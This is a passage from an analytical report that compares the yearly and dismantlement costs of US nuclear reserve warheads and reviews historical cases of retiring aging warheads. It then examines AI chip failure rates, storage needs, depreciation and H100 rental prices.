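| Upkeep shared by several types | $0.7 billion | Almost none |
| Dismantlement and protection against sabotage | $0.2 billion | None until someone dismantles it |

The right-hand column is a judgment, since the Department of Energy does not sort its spending this way, but most entries are fairly easy to defend. For example, the research line includes $914 million for fusion experiments and $910 million for simulation and computing, which help scientists assess warheads without exploding them. They would need the same lasers and supercomputers even if the stockpile held only the 1,770 deployed warheads instead of about 3,700.

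NNSA has received or expects to request about $6.4 billion for the W87-1 warhead between 2025 and 2031, before it finishes the first one in 2033. The agency must pay for most of this design and testing whether it builds 200 warheads or 800.

Even NNSA may not know its full fixed costs. In 2026, GAO found that the agency had not fully assessed how much money its stewardship science would need and had no plans to do so. Officials said they had focused on buildings because of a deadline.

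Dividing the whole budget by the number of warheads would therefore be misleading. It gives $7.4 million per warhead per year, or about $14 billion a year for the 1,930 warheads in the hedge. But dismantling the entire hedge would save far less than that, because the United States would still need nearly all the same laboratories and factories.

A reserve can share fixed costs with a deployed force only as long as there is one. A country that took every warhead off its missiles but kept a few hundred in storage would have to pay those costs for the reserve alone. It could probably manage with fewer laboratories and a smaller budget, but its reserve would still look far more expensive per warhead than the American one does.

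### The price of one more warhead

The yearly cost of an extra reserve warhead, C, is roughly:

C = U + T + R / L

U is routine upkeep, T is replacement tritium, R is the cost of refurbishing the warhead once, and L is the number of years the refurbishment lasts.

**Upkeep.** The budget lines for particular warhead types total $1,144 million, or about $309,000 for each of the 3,700 warheads in the stockpile. Much of this pays for tests and reports that do not depend on the number of warheads. But a smaller active stockpile would need fewer short-lived parts, such as neutron generators, of which NNSA plans to make about 950 a year. If each additional active warhead adds a quarter of the average cost, U is about $77,000. A tenth, or about $31,000, seems more reasonable for an inactive warhead, which needs safety checks but no regular supply of new parts.

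The amount of tritium in each warhead is secret. If it is 4 grams, as outsiders often guess, a warhead loses about 0.22 grams a year. Dividing the $881 million tritium and uranium line by 2.6 kilograms gives $339,000 per gram, so T is about $75,000. This price per gram is probably too high, because it includes the uranium work and assumes that an extra gram costs as much as an average one. The estimate of T also assumes that the warhead already has its first filling. An inactive warhead has no tritium to replace, so its T is zero.

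**Refurbishment.** The W80-4 gives the best basis for a guess, because NNSA expects to finish the first one in 2027 and can then concentrate on production. Its projected funding for 2028 through 2031 totals $3.66 billion. If this pays for 500 warheads, R is $7.3 million. The 500 is an assumption. With 300 warheads R would be $12.2 million, and with 1,000 it would be $3.7 million. If each refurbishment lasts 25 years, which is within the range for the B61-12 and W80-4, then R / L for the 500-warhead case is about $293,000 a year.

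**Storage.** The Navy and Air Force keep warheads in guarded bunkers. Each bunker can hold a limited number because warheads stored too close together could start a nuclear chain reaction. Until the existing bunkers are full, storing one more warhead requires no new building and few if any extra guards, so the estimate treats this cost as zero.

| Yearly cost | Active, refurbished | Inactive, refurbished | Inactive, exempt from refurbishment |
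|---|---|---|---|
| Upkeep | $77,000 | $31,000 | $31,000 |
| Tritium | $75,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Refurbishment | $293,000 | $293,000 | $0 |
| **Total** | **$445,000** | **$324,000** | **$31,000** |

Refurbishment is by far the largest cost. Removing the tritium and other short-lived parts saves about a quarter of the yearly total, and skipping refurbishment saves most of the rest.

The 1,930 reserve warheads would cost about $860 million a year, or 3 percent of the weapons budget, if all of them were active and refurbished, and about $60 million a year if all were inactive and exempt from refurbishment. The actual cost must fall between these figures because the reserve contains both kinds, but the government does not publish the proportions.

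These numbers could easily be off by a factor of two or three. A deliberately pessimistic estimate includes the extra warhead's full average share of upkeep and shared production work, together about $619,000 a year. For refurbishment, dividing the entire $3.2 billion modernization request by 200 warheads a year, roughly the number NNSA delivered in 2023, makes R about $16 million. That figure includes design work on warheads that do not exist yet. With tritium, the total is about $1.3 million a year per warhead, or $2.6 billion for the whole reserve, which is still less than a tenth of the weapons budget.

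An exempt warhead is cheap to keep partly because the government has postponed any refurbishment. If the warhead needed refurbishment before returning to service, the work would cost at least several million dollars, and much more if NNSA had to restart a closed production line. Waiting still makes financial sense because most warheads in long-term reserve will never return to service. The main disadvantage of waiting is the time refurbishment would take.

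### Compared with taking it apart

The Department of Energy wants $90.8 million for dismantlement in 2027, up from $82.4 million in 2026. This pays for taking weapons apart, disposing of their components, and studying the hazards of old parts. It also pays for safety studies of retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, so warheads continue to cost money after the military gives them up.

The average cost of dismantling a warhead depends on how many NNSA dismantles in a year. It would be about $1.8 million at 50 a year, $900,000 at 100, and $450,000 at 200. These figures are probably too high, because some of the money goes toward clearing out parts from weapons that NNSA dismantled earlier. The program also recovers enriched uranium and lithium for other weapons programs, and uranium for the Navy's reactors.

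If dismantling a warhead costs $900,000, it would pay for itself in about two years for an active, refurbished warhead and in 29 years for an inactive one exempt from refurbishment. Someone will presumably have to dismantle the inactive warhead eventually, so keeping it mostly postpones that expense. A government that wants to save money therefore has a decent reason to cut the warheads it keeps ready for use, but very little reason to hurry to dismantle inactive ones that it doesn't refurbish.

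## Has aging led governments to give up reserve warheads?

There is no publicly known case of a government giving up a reserve warhead simply because it was wearing out. The United States usually gave up warheads because they no longer had a missile to carry them or because another weapon had replaced them. Russia comes closer to being such a case, because its warheads expire sooner and it had little money in the 1990s to renew them. But Russia's largest cuts also began with a political decision.

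New parts would not make a warhead useful again if it no longer has a missile to carry it or a military purpose, so such a warhead is more like an obsolete chip than a decayed warhead is.

Here are five American types, in order of age.

| Warhead | In service from | What the government did | What seems to have decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| B53 bomb | 1962 | Retired it in 1997 | A newer bomb took over its targets |
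| W76-0 | 1978 | Refurbished some and is retiring the rest | The military needed fewer |
| W80-1 | 1982 | Is refurbishing it for a new missile | The military still wants it |
| W84 | 1983 | Stored it for about 18 years, then dismantled it | A treaty banned its missile |
| B83-1 bomb | 1983 | Ordered its retirement in 2022, but still had some in 2026 | Cost, limited usefulness and a replacement |

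The last three are almost the same age. If age were decisive, the W80-1 should have been given up first, since it is slightly older than the other two. But the government is spending billions of dollars to keep it for decades more, while the W84 no longer exists. Different designs do age differently, and secret tests may have found the W84 in worse shape, but the simpler, public explanation is that the W80-1 still has a missile.

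### The W84 and the W87

The W84 was the warhead for an American cruise missile that was based in Europe and designed to be launched from trucks. In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all missiles of that class and their launchers. The treaty let each side keep its warheads, so when the United States destroyed the missiles, which it finished doing by 1991, it put the W84s in storage.

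In 2007, the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, still counted 383 of these warheads, all inactive and slated for dismantlement. Kristensen and colleagues report that the Pantex Plant has now dismantled the last one, after about 15 years of work. The government announced this in a 2024 plan, so the work must have begun around 2009.

After the W84 lost its only missile, the United States kept the warhead for almost two decades before starting to dismantle it. This is evidence against the idea that states readily destroy a reserve once it has lost its use. One likely reason for the delay is that keeping the warheads cost very little. At roughly $31,000 a year for each inactive warhead that nobody refurbishes, 383 of them would cost about $12 million a year.

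Another reason to keep a warhead without a missile is that a different missile may later use it. The Air Force had put the W87 on the Peacekeeper, a large land-based missile, and the W87s went into storage when the Peacekeeper retired. In October 2006, the Air Force began moving them onto an older missile, the Minuteman III, to replace the W62, a warhead dating from 1970. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, ten W87s were active and 543 were inactive by the start of 2007. The Air Force was then deploying about one a week and planned to have 330 in place by 2009.

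The W62 was the oldest warhead in the arsenal, and its age may well have been one reason the government gave it up. But the government already had several hundred newer warheads in storage to replace it, so it didn't have to accept a smaller force on account of the W62's age.

A retired warhead can sit for years before it is dismantled, so the W84's long wait might also have had little to do with its worth. Dismantling warheads takes trained staff, special equipment and space at Pantex, which also has to assemble and inspect the warheads that the military is keeping. Kristensen and colleagues calculate that the United States dismantled an average of more than 1,000 warheads a year in the 1990s but only 69 in 2023. At the 2023 rate, dismantling the roughly 1,340 retired warheads now waiting would take 19 years.

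### The B53 and the W76-0

The B53 was a nine-megaton bomb from the early 1960s, and by the end of its life its main purpose was to destroy deeply buried command bunkers. It lacked modern safety features, a design fault that had been there since the bomb was new.

The United States nevertheless kept about 50 B53 bombs until 1997, when the B61-11 entered service and replaced them. The B61-11 is a much smaller bomb that penetrates the ground before exploding, and engineers made it by modifying a bomb already in the stockpile. The B53 was 35 years old when the government retired it, but the government had accepted its age while no other weapon could do its job. Pantex dismantled the last B53 in 2011.

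Aging mattered more for the W76-0, the original version of the main American submarine warhead. As the W76-0 approached the end of its planned life, the government had to decide how many to refurbish into the newer W76-1. Those it didn't refurbish would eventually become unusable.

The United States seems to have kept only about half of the W76 warheads it had in 2007. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's table for that year lists 3,030. Kristensen and colleagues now estimate that the submarine force has at most about 1,920 warheads of all types. About 400 of those are probably W88s, if that number has changed little since 2007, which would leave about 1,500 W76s in all versions. The two estimates come from different years, and neither is official.

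Aging explains why the government had to choose which warheads to refurbish, since a warhead that lasted forever could have stayed in its bunker without anyone paying for new parts. But the government refurbished only the half it wanted, and aging doesn't explain why it wanted that many.

The Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification* still lists the old version, the W76-0, nearly two decades after the first W76-1 appeared. It includes plans for new tritium reservoirs only in the refurbished versions.

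### The B83-1

The B83-1 is the most powerful weapon left in the American stockpile, with a yield of up to 1.2 megatons. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the United States had 626 B83s in 2007, about half of them inactive.

The Department of Defense planned no life extension for the B83-1 bomb, and in 2020 it listed the bomb as "retired by 2025". But Kristensen and colleagues write that the first Trump administration committed to keeping the bomb and that President Biden's 2022 nuclear review reversed this commitment. According to the Arms Control Association, Biden's first budget request had still included money to sustain it.

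A senior defense official told The Washington Times (2022) that the bomb was "costly to maintain and of increasingly limited value". Age probably adds to the maintenance cost, since old weapons need more repairs, but the official's second reason is about usefulness. NNSA similarly cited a national security memorandum describing a reduced need for the weapon, Defense Daily reports, when it proposed cutting $28 million from the bomb's 2024 budget. Kristensen and colleagues list age, high yield and redundancy as the reasons the bomb had long been a target for retirement.

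Military planners still wanted a way to destroy large or deeply buried targets. The government responded with the B61-13, a guided bomb with a yield of around 360 kilotons. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Congress Funds Nuclear Bunker-Buster Prototype*, this was supposed to allow the B83-1 to be retired. The B83-1 is quite close to obsolete in the ordinary sense. It works as well as before, but the Air Force now prefers the B61-13, which is less powerful but more accurate, for most of the same targets.

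Kristensen and colleagues expected the B83-1 to be formally retired in 2025, but it wasn't. They think a small number remained in early 2026 and that the government is probably waiting for the replacement, the B61-13, to enter service. The 2027 budget request still includes money to maintain the B83-1. NNSA has begun delivering B61-13s to the Air Force, and NNSA (2026) announced in July that it had finished the year's supply of their sealed second-stage units three months early. It expects to move the B61-13 from production to routine upkeep in fiscal 2028, and the B83-1 may be retired around then.

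The budget request lists the exchange of limited-life components as routine work for every warhead type except the B83. The Department of Energy seems to have stopped planning for new short-lived parts for the B83 because the bomb is due to be retired. If so, the last B83-1s would be badly aged because of the decision to retire them, and anyone who inspected them might mistake their condition for the reason they were retired.

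### Soviet and Russian tactical warheads

Tactical warheads are meant for use on the battlefield or at sea, in weapons such as artillery shells, short-range missiles and depth charges. The Soviet Union had many thousands of them in 1991, and within a few weeks of being asked, it promised to give up most of them. One explanation is that they were about to expire anyway.

Western analysts usually put the design life of Soviet and Russian warheads at about ten to fifteen years. Instead of extending their lives, as the United States does, the Soviet Union relied on its factories, which regularly took old warheads apart and used the nuclear material to make new ones. An arsenal of this kind needs constant production. If the factories remake P warheads a year and each one lasts L years, the number they can sustain is:

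S = P × L

The real figures are secret, but an invented example shows how aging could shrink an arsenal. If factories remake 1,000 warheads a year and each warhead lasts 12 years, the factories can sustain an arsenal of 12,000. If a shortage of money cuts production to 300 a year, they can sustain only 3,600, and the arsenal will shrink to that number within about 12 years even if nobody decides to reduce it. So aging could in principle have eliminated much of the Russian reserve without any treaty.

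Some evidence suggests that aging has led governments to give up reserve warheads. According to Transitions, a magazine about the former communist countries, the Soviet Union began dismantling obsolete warheads on a large scale in the late 1980s, well before it promised any cuts. Some scholars also count the aging of warheads and their delivery vehicles among the causes of the reductions, along with inertia and bureaucratic politics.

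In *Tactical Nuclear Arms Control?*, a chapter written in early 2002, Alexander Pikayev attributes the reductions of the 1990s more to decisions made early in that decade and to Russia's economic hardship than to aging. He calculated that Russia's defense budget for 2002 would be about $9.2 billion, or 2.5 percent of the American one. According to Russian military sources he cites, nuclear forces had taken 90 percent of the money for new equipment in 1999, when the army urgently needed weapons for the war in Chechnya. A short warhead life matters much more to a government with so little money, because it has to keep paying to remake the warheads.

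The timing of the original promise suggests a political motive. On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, and President Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar cuts on October 5. Soviet warheads are unlikely to have reached the end of their lives in those eight days. Frank von Hippel, a physicist who has advised the White House, wrote that the initiatives grew out of fear about what would happen to nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union fell apart. Small, portable weapons scattered among military units were an obvious worry.

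The terms of the promises also had little to do with the weapons' age. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* lists all nuclear artillery munitions among the weapons Gorbachev agreed to eliminate, which would include newly made shells. Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* describes an American pledge to eliminate every ground-launched tactical weapon but put some of the naval ones in central storage. Many of the ground-launched weapons had lost their purpose by then. Germany was united and the Soviet army was leaving Eastern Europe, so a short-range shell fired from western Germany would have landed in Germany or in a country that was no longer an enemy. The naval weapons could still be useful, and the United States implicitly reserved the right to put them back on ships in a crisis.

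Aging may still have played a smaller role. Gorbachev may have found it easier to agree because many of his warheads would soon have needed remaking. He would then have been giving up less than it appeared from the number of warheads, and saving his factories a good deal of work. The argument for destroying chips is similar. But the United States made the first offer, and its warheads lasted longer, so a deal clearly didn't require short-lived warheads.

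It is also hard to say how many warheads the Soviet Union and Russia destroyed. *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges*, a declassified American intelligence memorandum from the Director of Central Intelligence, estimated that the unilateral promises would lead to the destruction or central storage of almost 75 percent of Soviet tactical warheads. Nobody could check which warheads were destroyed and which were stored. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers, estimates that the two countries withdrew perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons from service. It also notes that the promises were not legally binding and included no means of verification.

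### A later dispute about storage

About ten years later, Russia and the United States argued over whether stored warheads should be destroyed. The United States was planning to cut its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200, mostly by moving warheads into storage. Pikayev estimated that as many as 4,000 could return to service, some of them within weeks. He thought Russia would find it very difficult to maintain a similar reserve. By early 2002, Russian officials were asking that both sides eliminate warheads as well as remove them from missiles.

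It makes sense that the country less able to maintain a reserve would want both sides to give theirs up. The United States would be giving up much more, because it could keep its thousands of reserve warheads for decades, while Russia might not be able to afford to replace its own. The treaty that the two presidents signed that May did not require either side to destroy any warheads, and the American defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, indicated that most of the warheads removed from missiles would stay in the stockpile.

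Short-lived warheads don't fully explain Russia's position. Two years earlier, in January 2000, it had rejected an American proposal to let each side monitor the other's warheads, even though its own expired just as quickly then. Pikayev suggests that Russia was worried about exposing its tactical warheads, which might share storage sites with the strategic ones. The two countries were also quarreling over missile defense.

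### How much the cases can support

These are only a few cases, and almost all the detailed evidence is American. The Nuclear Weapon Archive counts 26 types in the active US arsenal in 1991 and eight by 2007, so most of the types the United States gave up in those years aren't covered here. The reasons for giving up a warhead can also overlap. The B83-1 was old, expensive and less useful all at once, so we can't tell how long it would have lasted with only one of those problems.

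Secrecy probably makes aging look less important than it was. An official who knew that a warhead had become unreliable would have good reason to cite its "limited value" instead. A serious fault could have been the deciding reason in one of these cases without anyone outside the government finding out.

American warheads age slowly and engineers can usually repair them, so the United States has rarely had to choose between destroying a reserve and letting it become useless within a few years. Russia came closer to facing that choice, but it could remake the warheads it most wanted. According to Pikayev, it planned in 2000 to keep a few thousand tactical warheads deployed.

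The record only weakly supports the premise that a reserve is easy to give up when it has little useful life left. Expiring warheads may have made some cuts easier for Moscow once it had political reasons to make them. The W84 case suggests that a government without such reasons may keep a nearly useless weapon for years, particularly if storing it costs little.

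## How fast do AI chips wear out and lose market value?

AI chips wear out slowly. In the best recent records, operators replaced fewer than 1 percent of their chips each year, and most causes of wear stop when a chip is turned off. Market value is much less steady. The price of renting an H100 fell by about 70 percent from its peak to late 2025, then rose for most of 2026. Physical aging therefore gives almost no support to the premise that stored chips lose most of their value within a few years, while prices support it in some years and contradict it in others.

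### Failures in chips that are running

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), processors that do many simple calculations at once. Some of the most detailed records of GPU failures come from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that had 18,688 Nvidia GPUs, each on its own card. Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues report in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that Titan started well in 2013, with about one failure a week when the laboratory had expected one a day. One failure a week is roughly 0.3 percent of the cards a year.

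Failures began to climb in July 2015. At the peak, when the machine was about three and a half years old, it was losing an average of 12 nodes a day (each node is one GPU and the computer around it). A year at that rate would have affected 23 percent of the GPUs.

Engineers eventually found a manufacturing fault on the Titan supercomputer's GPU cards, though the GPU chips were sound. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, a resistor on the card was corroding as silver sulfide formed on it. Cards that ran hotter or worked harder failed more often. Nvidia no longer made the cards, so the laboratory could not replace them all. It found or commissioned enough spares to replace about 9,500 by July 2017, choosing the cards that an Nvidia model predicted were most likely to fail next.

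Min, Hong and colleagues (2023) studied 19,319 of Titan's older cards in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*. They counted 4,220 failures, or 22 percent, many after around three and a half years of service. The share would probably have been higher if Oak Ridge hadn't removed thousands of suspect cards first.

Anyone who had measured Titan's failure rate in 2014 would have predicted a very long life for it. If a reserve's chips are all one model from one production run, they could share a similar hidden fault, as warheads of one type can.

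For newer chips, the figure that people usually quote is 9 percent a year. It comes from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 language model on up to 16,384 H100s. The run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, attributes 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to the chips' high-bandwidth memory, which makes 220. Scaled up to a year and divided among the chips, that is:

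220 × (365 / 54) / 16,384 = 0.091

This figure is often repeated as the share of chips that die each year. *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025) quotes David Bader, a professor of data science, as saying that about 9 percent of GPUs fail each year, compared with roughly 5 percent of ordinary processors. But Zeoli points out that Meta counted interruptions to a job. After most memory errors, the chip switches to a spare row of memory and the job restarts on the same chip.

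In a newer Meta paper, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) describe a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If each server holds eight GPUs, this is about 0.1 interruptions per GPU per year. Memory and faulty computation in the GPUs caused 30 percent of the interruptions, so the annual rate comparable to Llama 3's 9 percent is about 3 percent.

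Part of the improvement came from isolating malfunctioning GPUs early. The 3 percent figure may also be too low, because Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes, which implies almost three times as many interruptions per chip.

Replacement records are more useful for judging how long a reserve would last, and they show much lower rates. Zeoli cites Delta, a research system at the University of Illinois. Its operators ran 448 A100s (the model before the H100) for 895 days and 608 H100s for 146 days, and replaced six cards in total. The yearly replacement rates were 0.36 percent for the A100 and 0.82 percent for the H100.

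However, these chips were fairly lightly used. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) found in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* that Delta's A100s were busy only about half the time, and its H100s, which were still new there, about a fifth. The H100 rate also works out to just two replaced cards, so the real rate could easily be two or three times higher. The best evidence for heavily used chips comes from Oak Ridge's later fleet of 27,756 V100s, an older Nvidia model. Zeoli reports that they ran at over 80 percent utilization for five and a half years and that only 0.4 percent ever had a double-bit error, the kind of memory error that often preceded failure on Titan.

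The table shows how many chips would be left if each of these rates stayed constant and nobody repaired anything.

| Yearly loss | Basis | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36% | A100s replaced on Delta | 98% | 96% |
| 0.82% | H100s replaced on Delta | 96% | 92% |
| 3% | Interruptions at Meta, 2026 | 86% | 74% |
| 9% | Interruptions in the Llama 3 run | 62% | 39% |

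The last two rows count every interruption as a chip failure, which is far too pessimistic. Even if a reserve lost 9 percent of its chips a year, it would have more than half of them left after seven years. Tritium, by comparison, decays by 5.5 percent a year.

### With the power off

A chip in storage should last longer than a chip in use, because much of the damage needs electricity. Current gradually pushes metal atoms along the chip's thinnest wires until a wire breaks. Voltage traps electric charge in the insulating layers of the transistors, which makes them switch more slowly. Repeated heating and cooling strains the solder joints, because the materials on either side of a joint expand by different amounts. These processes stop or nearly stop in a switched-off chip at a steady temperature.

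Silver in a resistor corrodes by reacting with sulfur in the air, whether or not the resistor is carrying a current, so cards with Titan's fault could have failed in a warehouse too. They would probably have failed more slowly there, because a stored card is much cooler. Sealing the cards away from damp and polluted air would protect them more than the lower temperature would.

Industry standards treat moisture as the main danger to loose chips. Water vapor soaks into a chip's plastic package and can crack it by turning to steam in a soldering oven. J-STD-033, a widely used standard from the electronics bodies IPC and JEDEC, therefore calls for sealed bags containing a drying agent and a card that changes color in damp air. A sealed bag should protect its contents for at least 12 months if kept below 40°C and 90 percent relative humidity.

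Those 12 months are the guaranteed life of the dry packaging, not of the chip, and a technician can bake the moisture out and reseal the parts. A finished AI card has already been through the soldering oven, so this danger mostly concerns unmounted chips.

Storing electronics for much longer is an established practice. Makers of aircraft and weapons often buy a lifetime's supply of a chip before its production ends. An international series of standards, IEC 62435, covers storage beyond a year, including how parts deteriorate, what conditions to keep them in and what records to keep.

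The other parts of a server may age worse than the chip. Power supplies usually contain electrolytic capacitors, whose insulating oxide layer weakens over years without voltage. Technicians can often restore the layer by raising the voltage slowly, but switching on an old supply at full power could destroy it. The small batteries on circuit boards run down, and solid-state drives can lose data. Under JEDEC's JESD218 standard, a data-center drive that has reached its rated amount of wear only has to hold its data for three months without power at 40°C. Losing data would not ruin the drive, but the owner of a reserve should keep copies of the software on something else.

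No public study seems to have followed AI chips through several years of unpowered storage, so any failure rate is a guess. A rate below 1 percent a year seems reasonable for chips kept cool and dry, with a small chance of a shared fault that affects far more of them.

An owner could look for shared faults by switching on a sample of chips each year, much as NNSA dismantles a sample of warheads. Testing chips is much easier because it normally leaves them usable. If one chip in a hundred had a fault, a random sample of 230 would include at least one faulty chip about 90 percent of the time. Chips in monitored storage are supposed to stay off, so the agreement would have to allow these tests and let inspectors watch them.

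### What a stored chip needs around it

An H100 is not much use on its own. Most data centers prefer the module version, which sits on a special board, normally with seven others, inside a server built for it. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, an essay by the lawyer Mihir Kshirsagar, lists power, cooling, networking and expertise as other things a buyer of a used H100 needs. A government taking one out of storage would need them too.

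Meta's records suggest which spare parts to store. About 18 percent of the interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues counted came from devices on the server's internal connections, 5 percent from network switches and cables, and 4 percent from solid-state drives. One bug in the drives' built-in software left them unable to save anything. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month in its AI systems, and many of the faults needed repair by the manufacturer. If a government restarted old servers after ten years, the manufacturer might no longer repair them.

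Data centers also change while servers sit in storage. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, a Chinese market report from September 2026, describes a shift from cabinets that draw 7 or 10 kilowatts to liquid-cooled ones that draw 20. A new hall built for liquid cooling may not have enough airflow for old air-cooled servers. The safest place to store a server is probably the hall where it used to run, with the cables still attached, but that leaves the hall and its power connection idle too.

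Manufacturers also stop supporting old chips. Nvidia's chips rely on CUDA, the company's programming software, and Zeoli notes that the version released in August 2025 dropped support for the V100's generation, eight years after launch. Microsoft's cloud retired its V100s the following month. Google's cloud retired its last P100s, an older model, in September 2026, after nine years. Both companies retired these chips for reasons other than hardware failure.

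An unsupported chip will still run the software it ran before. It may not run new models without extra programming, and nobody will fix newly discovered security holes. An owner can avoid most of these problems by storing matching software, firmware and manuals with the chips. Keeping some of the engineers who know how to use them would also be wise.

### Six years in the accounts, or two?

Companies depreciate a chip by spreading its cost over the years they expect to use it. The expected life has a big effect on profits. A $31,000 H100 costs its owner about $5,200 a year over six years but about $10,300 a year over three.

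The largest cloud companies mostly assume that their servers will last five or six years. Feeley (2026), in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*, reports that Meta extended the expected life of most of its servers to 5.5 years in January 2025, which cut that year's depreciation by $2.92 billion. Amazon shortened the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five. According to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation*, smaller clouds that specialize in AI assume four to five years.

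Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 American housing collapse, thinks these lives are far too long. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) reports his estimate that the big technology companies will understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Burry and Kshirsagar both put the realistic life at two or three years, according to an AFP article carried by SpaceDaily.

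Kshirsagar's earlier essay *Lifespan of AI Chips* put a chip's lifespan at one to three years. One of its two reasons is physical, based on an unnamed Google engineer's estimate that GPUs in heavy use survive one or two years, or three at most. That estimate is hard to believe, because the V100s at Oak Ridge ran for five and a half years. The blogger Sean Goedecke adds that, in February 2026, the head of Amazon's cloud business said the business had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia began making in 2020.

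Kshirsagar makes a better case for his other reason, obsolescence. Nvidia's newer GB200 runs trained models four to five times as fast as an H100. In his later essay, he adds that new generations arrive every 12 to 18 months and do more work per watt. He doubts there are enough buyers for all the old chips, because the companies equipped to run used H100s are largely the same ones trying to get rid of them.

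The usual reply is that old chips move to less demanding work. SiliconANGLE describes two years of training large models, two years of answering users in real time, and two years of jobs that can wait. Bader similarly estimates that a chip is used for 18 to 24 months in training and then another five years in inference. If so, Kshirsagar could be right about how long a chip stays at the cutting edge but wrong about how long it stays useful.

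According to Ma, analysts at the research firm Alpine Macro wrote that better software had made the five-year-old A100 two to three times as fast as it was originally, and that companies running finished models can often use a larger number of old chips instead of new ones. They also expected strong demand for older chips in China.

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* has more direct evidence. By March 2026, about half the suppliers SemiAnalysis asked had no H100s or similar chips left to rent. Some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years before, which should not happen to a product with a three-year life. SemiAnalysis sells data on this market and arranges some of the deals, so it benefits from describing the market as active, but price data from other firms are consistent with its findings.

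### How fast does the price fall?

An accounting life is a company's assumption about the future and may differ a lot from what a chip would sell for. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 paper by Cottier and colleagues, treats a chip's value as falling by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. If a chip is worth V<sub>0</sub> when new, its value after t years is:

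V(t) = V<sub>0</sub> × 10<sup>−0.14t</sup>

For one year this gives 10<sup>−0.14</sup>, or 0.72, so the chip loses 28 percent of its remaining value each year and half its value in a little over two years. The rate follows the improvement in how much computing a dollar buys, on the reasoning that nobody should pay more for an old chip than the same speed would cost in a new one.

| Age | Value at the 2024 rate | Six-year accounting life | Three-year accounting life |
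|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 72% | 83% | 67% |
| 3 years | 38% | 50% | 0% |
| 5 years | 20% | 17% | 0% |
| 10 years | 4% | 0% | 0% |

The 2024 rate falls between the two sides of the accounting dispute. A six-year life overstates the chip's value in the middle years but is about right by the fifth, while a three-year life writes off the chip when it still has over a third of its value. At the 2024 rate, a chip would lose most of its value within three years and 80 percent within five, which is the main point for the argument about stored chips.

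Actual prices have moved less smoothly. Most used chips are sold privately, so the best public evidence is rental prices. Kshirsagar wrote in December 2025 that H100 rents had fallen from a peak of over $8 an hour to around $2.50. He also cited the data firm Silicon Data, which put the H100 at $2.10 and the older A100 at $1.35. He concluded that the secondary market could not support a chip life of five or six years.

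The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract then rose almost 40 percent, from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis's survey of more than 100 companies. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, uses Silicon Data's figures to track the rise into August. Nebius, an AI cloud company, raised its price again on October 1, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

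| Date | H100 rent per hour | Type of price |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | Over $8 | Rental rate cited by Kshirsagar |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract |
| December 2025 | $2.10 | Silicon Data |
| January 2026 | Just under $2 | Silicon Data |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract |
| August 2026 | Close to $3 | Silicon Data |
| September 2026 | $3.85 | Nebius, without a long contract |
| October 2026 | $4.50 | Nebius, without a long contract |

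Only prices of the same type are comparable. Renting without a long contract usually costs more, so the jump from $3 in August to $3.85 in September isn't evidence that prices rose. But every type of price with figures for two dates in 2026 went up. The Silicon Data price rose from about $2 in January to almost $3 in August. At the 2024 rate of decline, it would have fallen to $1.66.

In October 2026, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published a wider comparison using figures from Ornn Data. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, H100 rents had risen 35 percent since January, and even A100 rents were up. Rents for every model were 9 to 143 percent higher than they would have been under a six-year straight-line decline. iXBT's *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives the H100's rise since January as 54 percent. Its lowest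 and highest figures are also 9 and 143 percent, so the 54 percent may be the H100's gap from the straight line rather than its rise since January.

SemiAnalysis attributes the shortage mainly to demand from AI systems that write software, generate video and carry out long tasks. Memory chips also became much more expensive, which raised the price of new servers and led some companies to delay or cancel orders. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in October that even an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier, because computing power was still scarce.

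Over a longer period, though, the 2024 rate fits surprisingly well. If rents peaked at $8 in the summer of 2023 and stood at $3 in August 2026, the average yearly fall was log<sub>10</sub>(8/3) / 3, or 0.14 orders of magnitude. The match is partly luck, since the prices are of different types and the first comes from a shortage. Starting from October 2025 would give a negative rate of depreciation. One year of prices, whether rising or falling, is a poor basis for predicting what a chip will be worth after five years in storage.

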